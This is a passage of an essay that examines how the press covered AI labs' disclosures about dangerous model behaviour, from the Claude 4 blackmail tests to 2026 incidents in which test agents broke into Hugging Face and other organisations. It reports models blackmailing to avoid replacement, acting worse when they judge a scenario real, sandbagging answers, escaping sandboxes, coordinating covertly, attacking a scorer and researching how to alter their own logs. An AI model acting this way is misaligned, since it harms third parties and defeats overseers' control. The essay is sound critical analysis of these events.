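All five reporters made it clear in their articles that this was a test, but that was missing from the headlines. People who saw only the headlines could not tell that the engineer was fictional, and *Fortune*'s headline reads like news about a real man's marriage.

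Three of the five reporters replaced 84% with a vaguer word. This may have been the better choice, because the number looks like a general rate of misbehaviour unless the writer takes a few sentences to explain the set-up. PC Gamer put the number in its headline and then had to explain that it "requires context".

The BBC's report was the most complete on the points in the table. It quoted Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that the problem was "not just Claude". Lynch gave no figures, so readers had only his word about the other companies. The BBC also reported Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

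Nolan also reported, well below the blackmail in the article, that early versions of Opus 4 had complied with dangerous requests, such as helping to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. A malicious customer could have exploited this flaw without a fictional scenario like the affair in the blackmail test.

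### The same test on sixteen models

Anthropic supplied the missing figures a month later in *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, 100 times each. In one version, researchers gave each model the goal of serving American interests, which clashed with the plans of the fictional company's new management, and told it that it would be replaced. In another, they gave the model no goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities.

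| Model | Developer | Blackmail with a goal conflict and a replacement threat | Blackmail with a replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% | about 0% |

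Lynch was mostly right, since models from several companies attempted blackmail at high rates. But GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero when the researchers removed the goal conflict, and no model attempted blackmail when they removed the threat as well. A single percentage for each model therefore doesn't show how much the behaviour depended on these triggers.

The researchers had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had removed alternatives to misbehaving, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried persuasion and failed. This is a sensible way to look for a flaw, but it means the rates partly measure how hard the researchers searched for misbehavior. The comparison between companies is also uneven because they searched only on Claude.

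Another experiment shows how easily the blackmail rate changed. The researchers told Opus 4 that it was either in a test or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. Even if it had attempted blackmail in every remaining run, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the rates in the table.

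This result could be reassuring, because the model usually recognised the story as fake, or worrying, because it behaved worse when it called the story real. Anthropic leaned towards the worrying interpretation but said it could not be sure, since what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. It therefore wrote about what the model "stated". The Decoder made the claim Anthropic had avoided, reporting that Opus 4 blackmailed more when it "believed" the situation was real.

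In June 2025, a year before AI agents broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic wrote that it had "not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments" and that it did not expect such scenarios to be common with the models of the time. The Decoder wrote that, according to Anthropic, the behaviour "isn't a rare glitch". Anthropic's closest statement was that the behaviour was not a quirk of any one company's approach, which concerns how many developers' models do it, not how often they do it outside a laboratory.

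VentureBeat put the top rate of 96% in its headline and gave the range for leading models as 65% to 96%. But five of the sixteen models in that experiment scored between zero and 51%. Fortune (2025) reported on the study more carefully, quoting the researchers' admission that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Unlike a system card, it described what outsiders did with a model already on sale. Anthropic said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to spies using Claude Code, its programming tool. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted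 about 30 organisations, and Claude had done 80–90% of the work of breaking in.

Anthropic also disclosed that only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. It said Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Readers had to get further into the report to find these details, as they did to find the word "ineffective" in the GPT-4 card.

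Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and did not explain publicly why it blamed China. Companies that report an attack usually publish these indicators, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the intruders used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruders. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the attackers' methods, and Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

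Tentler's doubt is weaker than the complaint about evidence, because well-funded spies might have put in more effort than most users do. But the figure of 80–90% is a share of the steps, which is hard to interpret without more detail because some steps are harder than others. Choosing whom to attack and what to steal may be the hardest part. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement the next day, changing its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

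Tom's Hardware attributed the claims to Anthropic in its headline, using the words "says" and "alleges", but in the article it stated as fact that advancing AI had now allowed smaller teams with fewer resources to run complex campaigns like this one. The suspected attacker, however, was a state, which has plenty of resources. This was nearly the reverse of the blackmail story, where the caution appeared in the articles but not in the headlines.

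Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding technical details from the public. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had notified the targets and the authorities, and it could have given them the details privately. Much of the best evidence was presumably in Anthropic's own records of the attackers' conversations with Claude, which other attackers could use as instructions. However, the investigators came from Anthropic's own Threat Intelligence team, and outsiders had to rely on their account. The blackmail study is easier to trust because Anthropic released its code, which lets sceptics rerun the tests.

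### Should laboratories get credit for publishing bad results?

Critics have asked AI companies for years to be more open about what their models do wrong, and Anthropic was open in this way when it published its blackmail test. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for publishing model cards late or not at all, while Anthropic had published a full report at launch. That report disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic then got the headlines about blackmail, although Google's model blackmailed at about the same rate. Such coverage gives companies a reason to test less or to publish less of what they find.

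Laboratories also influence coverage through the scenarios they design. Anthropic's researchers could have threatened to replace the model in many settings, and they wrote a story with an affair, a deadline and a secret. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison called the blackmail one of the "most entertaining details" in the Claude 4 system card and found the media attention unsurprising. The June study also tested whether models would leak a company's confidential documents to a rival. All sixteen did at least occasionally, and three did every time. Leaking documents seems a likelier way for an office assistant to cause harm, but VentureBeat and *Fortune* both put blackmail in the headline.

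Anthropic also chose the vocabulary, comparing the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company and writing that their behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". It could have written just as accurately that the models usually produced a threatening email in a fictional scenario that left them few other options. In Entman's terms, the comparison with an employee identifies a problem and a culprit and suggests a remedy: closer supervision and more safety research. Anthropic does that research, though whether the warnings help it commercially is a separate question.

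Both readings can be true, and a company's motives are hard to establish from a document. It is easier to check whether the company described the test conditions alongside the behavior it reported. Anthropic's Claude 4 card mentions the invented emails in the same passage as the 84% figure, so editors were mostly responsible for the misleading headlines. OpenAI's GPT-4 card did not put the conditions beside the behavior, and even a careful reporter could not have known that a researcher was at the keyboard.

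Outside testers could help by publishing their own accounts on launch day, but in both of these cases the public first learned of their findings from the company that made the model. The Alignment Research Center's transcript came out after the TaskRabbit story had spread. Axios got Apollo Research's harshest comments on Opus 4, including that it had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, from notes in Anthropic's own report.

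## Were the restricted releases of 2026 a repeat of GPT-2?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. That September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Both were restricted releases, in which a laboratory gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to chosen users. A restricted release can continue indefinitely, whereas a staged release like GPT-2's is supposed to end with everyone having the full model.

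### The flaws Anthropic reported

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

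Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to have a head start.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, explained some of the flaws. The best known had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A message with an absurd position number could make OpenBSD delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine. Finding this flaw took about a thousand runs, which cost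 under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Anthropic featured it as one of three examples in its announcement, but stated only in the technical post that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to use in an attack.

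The better evidence of danger was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attacks, called exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to combine small footholds into complete attacks had worried them most.

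Outsiders could check only a little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial answer, they published hashes, short codes calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had already written the document in April, but this won't show that the flaw is serious.

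The count of "thousands" is an extrapolation. The model rated the severity of its own findings, and contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues then estimated how many critical and severe flaws there would be if the rest held up equally well. The method is reasonable, but few headlines have room to explain it.

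### "Too dangerous to release", again

Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview "generally available". Its announcement did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", and neither had OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* said that the company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly, and that no major developer had made such a decision since GPT-2. It added that experts took the model's abilities seriously but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

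The fullest comparison was The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The article begins by saying that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release, which attributes the wording of 2019 headline writers to OpenAI. It also says that Anthropic's older model completely took over one program in a test where Anthropic reported no complete takeovers by that model. But the article's main argument is sound. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of text and a list of worries, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs.

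The Decoder also noted that Jack Clark had a part in both episodes. As OpenAI's policy director, he explained the GPT-2 decision to reporters and to Congress. He later co-founded Anthropic and became its head of public benefit in March 2026. Somebody senior at Anthropic therefore knew very well how the press treats a withheld model, though this doesn't show that the company copied a publicity plan.

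Anthropic's video about Project Glasswing gave reporters a quotable claim from Nicholas Carlini, one of the company's security researchers, who said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life combined. Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was justified this time. The headline of his own piece, Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, led with his support for the restriction.

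Some of the support for Anthropic was indirect. The Decoder cited Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, who said that AI-written reports of security flaws had suddenly changed from rubbish to something he had to take seriously. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing reports they had received before Anthropic's announcement. Their experience is good evidence that AI had become dangerous in this field, but it does little to show whether Mythos Preview was more dangerous than existing tools.

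The business press was often plainer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described the decision and attributed the warning to the company. Banks and governments also reacted. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, a blog and a fairly weak source, lists an emergency meeting of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and the heads of Wall Street banks. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, people disagreed about how much the model mattered, but governments agreed that they needed somebody independent to check.

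### What the British testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos Preview and had been running the same kinds of hacking tests on AI models since 2023. It published its own account of the results, whereas the public had to learn the results for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 from the companies that made them.

The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos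 Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no defenders or security software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because it was still improving when it reached the maximum amount of computing the testers allowed. An attacker who could pay for more computing might have done better.

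Two headlines show how much depends on which part of this an editor keeps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* has the main caveat in its title. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts a word in quotation marks that does not appear in the institute's post, where the phrase was "a step up over previous frontier models". (It also uses the institute's old name.)

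The results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI had nearly caught up by then. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well ahead of its revised forecast. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

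### How Mythos reached more people

In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The same month, it released two versions of a stronger model, Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, and Fable 5, which was released to the public with safeguards. Anthropic may have thought Fable's safeguards were good enough for a model that refused most hacking work, but readers of the two announcements could reasonably have been confused.

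*Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help with some AI research without telling the user. After developers and researchers protested, Anthropic changed the model to refuse openly or to pass the question to a weaker model and say so.

Then the American government intervened, whereas in 2019 OpenAI alone had decided who could use GPT-2 and when. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic had withdrawn the models worldwide after an American export control order. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that by 27 June the company had permission to restore access for selected organisations.

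On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The first level is for organisations that defend their own systems, the second also allows authorised practice attacks, and the third covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight systems. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the American government jointly vet members of the third level.

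A test of another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, shows what these levels do. The company gave the model ten simulated hacking operations, five times each.

| Access | Attempts in which safeguards blocked the model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, at the first request | 0 |
| First level | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Second level | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The same model was useless to one customer for this work and completed two-thirds of it for another. Neither "released" nor "withheld" describes such a model well, so a headline that uses either word will mislead some readers.

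Access continued to widen through the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer hacking-related requests than the previous version. Business customers could now use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the vetting scheme. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that Mythos 5.2 was open to vetted American government security teams.

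### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's warning came before its model was finished. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches it by doing either of two things without human help:

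- finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and writing working exploits for them
- planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

With the phrase "cannot rule out", OpenAI expressed uncertainty, much as it had about GPT-2 in 2019. This time the company put the uncertainty in the words that reporters were most likely to quote. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Later in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained why the company was slowing development more generally.

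On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said, without the earlier hedge, that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of OpenAI's models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it attacked a well-defended browser with an exploit that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

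This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, but the threshold requires exploits in "many" protected systems, and the expert assessment that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not name either one, and readers had to trust the company for the rest.

Officials briefed reporters on a conference call that day. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) made the safeguards sound like proof of how good the model was. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported what customers would and would not get, and relayed OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

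The rollout began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work; wider access for defenders was to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the outside groups that tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend and stays within their limits.

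### The model OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, is superficially the closest repeat of 2019 because OpenAI held back the whole model. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release. The headline in Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, is accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was too powerful.

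OpenAI gave a different reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) later quoted the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had worried that people might misuse GPT-2, but its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior, which checking customers' identities would not have fixed.

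OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reported that it successfully attacked recently disclosed browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits so that the new model refused more hacking requests, and admitted that this model was less useful than the old one for permitted security work. Anthropic's public model began refusing fewer hacking requests the same month.

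Infobae also reported tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular phone operating system. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These limits are consistent with the Critical rating, because a system can be well defended without being fully protected, but they are useful context for the word "critical" in a headline.

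### The three cases side by side

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks | Attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance, by a user or by the model itself |
| Evidence published at first | A list of possible misuses and hand-picked samples | Several explained flaws, exploit tests, and hashes for flaws not yet repaired | On 7 August, only a summary of internal tests; on 1 September, scores and descriptions of attacks |
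| Independent checks | None at first; research partners later | AI Security Institute, in its own publication | AI Security Institute and Apollo Research on alignment, in OpenAI's system card |
| Who had access | Some reporters, then research partners; everyone had a small version | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | The public, without the strongest cyber functions; testers, with them |
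| Time until wider release or a rival | Six months to a copy, nearly nine to full release | About five weeks until tests put a rival near its level; two months to a public successor with safeguards | Under four weeks from first warning to limited public release |
| Harm observed since | No obvious wave of misuse | No well-documented attack with this model | No well-documented attack with this model |

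The 2026 releases most resembled GPT-2 in how they became news. In all three cases the company decided when to tell the public about the danger, supplied the first evidence and chose who could use the model. It also got prominent coverage for a product that most readers could not try, and all such warnings raise the question of whether publicity was part of the purpose. The most important claims were the hardest to check. Sceptical researchers could not test the full GPT-2 in 2019 or examine an unrepaired flaw or an unnamed browser in 2026.

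Anthropic's claim about Mythos was easier to verify than OpenAI's claim about GPT-2. OpenAI could not have proved with a demonstration that fake news stories would fool enough people to matter, because that depends on the readers, the platform and the topic. Anthropic reported software flaws, which other people could confirm directly. The maintainers of OpenBSD did not need to trust the company, because they could read the report, crash a machine and repair the code, which they did before the announcement. A government laboratory then tested the model on the same tasks as its predecessors. People who dismissed Mythos as a second GPT-2 were therefore relying on a similarity between the two companies' press releases.

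The last row of the table is weak evidence either way. Unlike GPT-2, Mythos Preview never became a free download, and the public versions of later models refuse the work that made Mythos Preview alarming. If no attacks follow, the restriction may have prevented them, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. Bloomberg noted that test versions of both companies' models got into outsiders' systems in 2026, but that happened during the companies' own testing. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

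### Did defenders use the time?

In 2019 the critic Zachary Lipton argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others would soon build the same thing. Anthropic made almost the same prediction about Mythos Preview and treated it as the reason for withholding the model. Withholding it gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws, so the number of flaws fixed is a better measure of Project Glasswing than the number found.

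Anthropic reported in October that its partners had verified at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July, and that its own scanning of open-source software had found about 5,500 more. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or severe. Punto Informatico pointed out in *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* that the data came from only 33 organisations. The partners counted the flaws themselves, mostly in private code that nobody else can inspect. They had released over 9,300 repairs by then, or about 7% of the flaws if each repair fixed one.

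The record for open-source software looks worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, examined Anthropic's own list of findings in November. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. VulnCheck also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, two of which attackers had exploited.

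Poireault (2026) summarized this count accurately in the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He also reported that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. That is a poor result compared with the 89% agreement among Anthropic's contractors in April, but the contractors judged how serious a sample of findings was, while curl's maintainers judged whether a later batch of reports on a single program described security flaws. Still, curl's maintainers had no reason to favor Anthropic, whereas the contractors were working for it.

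These figures alone don't show that the project failed. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, a list of fixes can lag behind the fixes, and a single repair in OpenBSD or Linux protects many machines. The figures don't support a public release in April either, since attackers would have had the same tool while nearly all the flaws were unfixed.

They do suggest the time was short. The AI Security Institute has estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards, trail the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from April, an open model as capable as the first Mythos Preview would be expected between August and November, when Anthropic's list showed about one in 175 findings as repaired.

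## What changed when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Earlier stories about dangerous AI had mostly described what people might do with a model, or what a model had done in an invented scenario. These break-ins had victims, who kept their own records and could speak publicly before the laboratory did.

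### Who spoke first

The table covers three of the main cases. Its last column describes early headlines from Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) in *Fortune*, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay | What an early headline emphasised |
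|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 5 days, then 5 more | An AI agent, with no laboratory named (Axios) |
| Three unnamed organisations | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest | An escape from a cage (Chan) |
| Statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 23 September | 97 days | A hack of Medicare itself (SBS News) |

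Google confirmed a similar case, involving three companies, only after a press report.

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intruder itself, which a victim must do before it can be the first to disclose an attack. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach. Two of the three stories therefore still began with a laboratory searching its own records. Both searches followed the attack on Hugging Face, so that company's alarm system was partly responsible for what the public learned that summer.

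### An attack with no known owner

Hugging Face runs a site where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion into the company's network. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an open model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. For five days, the story was that an unknown criminal had used AI as a weapon.

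Then OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had used a previously unknown software flaw to get from a closed test environment onto the internet. In Entman's terms, the problem stayed the same, but the attributed cause changed from a criminal to a laboratory's test.

OpenAI's headline was "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the headline could think a third party had attacked both companies. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true but incomplete. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. According to that timeline, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel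 some credentials and heard that they were already cancelled.

Hugging Face wasn't neutral either. Its business depends on open models, and its disclosure complained that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's post that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He may well be right, but a company in another business would probably have drawn a different lesson from the attack.

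### "Rogue", "escaped" and "misconfigured"

News reports soon settled on the word "rogue". Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of expert comments for journalists, introduced the case as an agent that "went rogue" and hacked a prominent start-up "by itself". The following week, PBS's report on Anthropic's case said that OpenAI had said its models went rogue. As with GPT-2, journalists had attributed their own wording to OpenAI. The company's post does not contain the word "rogue", and the company had described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal".

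"Escaped" is a fair word for what OpenAI's models did, since they had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but it fits Anthropic's case poorly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told Claude it had no internet access, but a "misconfiguration" had left the connection open. Claude was playing a game in which it had to break into a fictional target, and in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, it broke into real ones. Anthropic wrote that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape. The Fortune headline about a cage suggests that it had, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, also wrote that the models "broke out".

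But "misconfiguration" explains only how Claude reached the internet, not what it did there. In all four runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself to treat the internet as simulated and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems. A third, newer model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

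Anthropic disclosed all this itself, and admitted that the line between an operational failure and a badly behaved model isn't sharp. It judged its own case to be an operational failure and listed how it differed from OpenAI's. One difference it gave was that it had found the problem through a "proactive review". The same post said that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the review, which began two days later.

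The company's explanation was repeated elsewhere. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the breaches to "misconfigured test environments" and doesn't mention that one model continued after recognising that its target was real.

The choice of word matters because each suggests a different remedy. Engineers should fix a bad setting, whereas a model that went rogue should be retrained or contained. Security specialists had a third view. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called the Hugging Face story "a memorable headline" but described its lasting lessons as old ones, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and keeping track of passwords and keys.

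### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

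The investigators also corrected the motive OpenAI had given in July, when it wrote that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. Because of an unintended flaw in the benchmark, many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

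This account supports the word "rogue" better than OpenAI's July wording did. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. Others researched how to alter the records of their own actions. Yet nearly everything they did was aimed at passing a test OpenAI had set. "Rogue" is accurate in the sense of disobedient, though it could mislead readers into thinking the agents had ambitions of their own.

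The investigation was independent only within limits OpenAI set. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public from the report, though the investigators said they had disclosed any important removals. They also admitted worrying while editing that such a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

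OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators examined, which was mainly 7 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) pointed out this limit. OpenAI's handling of earlier trouble was out of scope, and it turned out to be the most embarrassing part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that in late May a team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how serious the May activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the earlier warnings in its headline, which moved the blame from the models to the company. The public has only OpenAI's own account of those weeks.

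OpenAI, which had caused the incident, had also changed its language by then. In July it had called it a security incident, but now it called it "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" and warned that other developers' models would soon be as capable. It also promised to slow the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards fell behind.

### The Medicare portal

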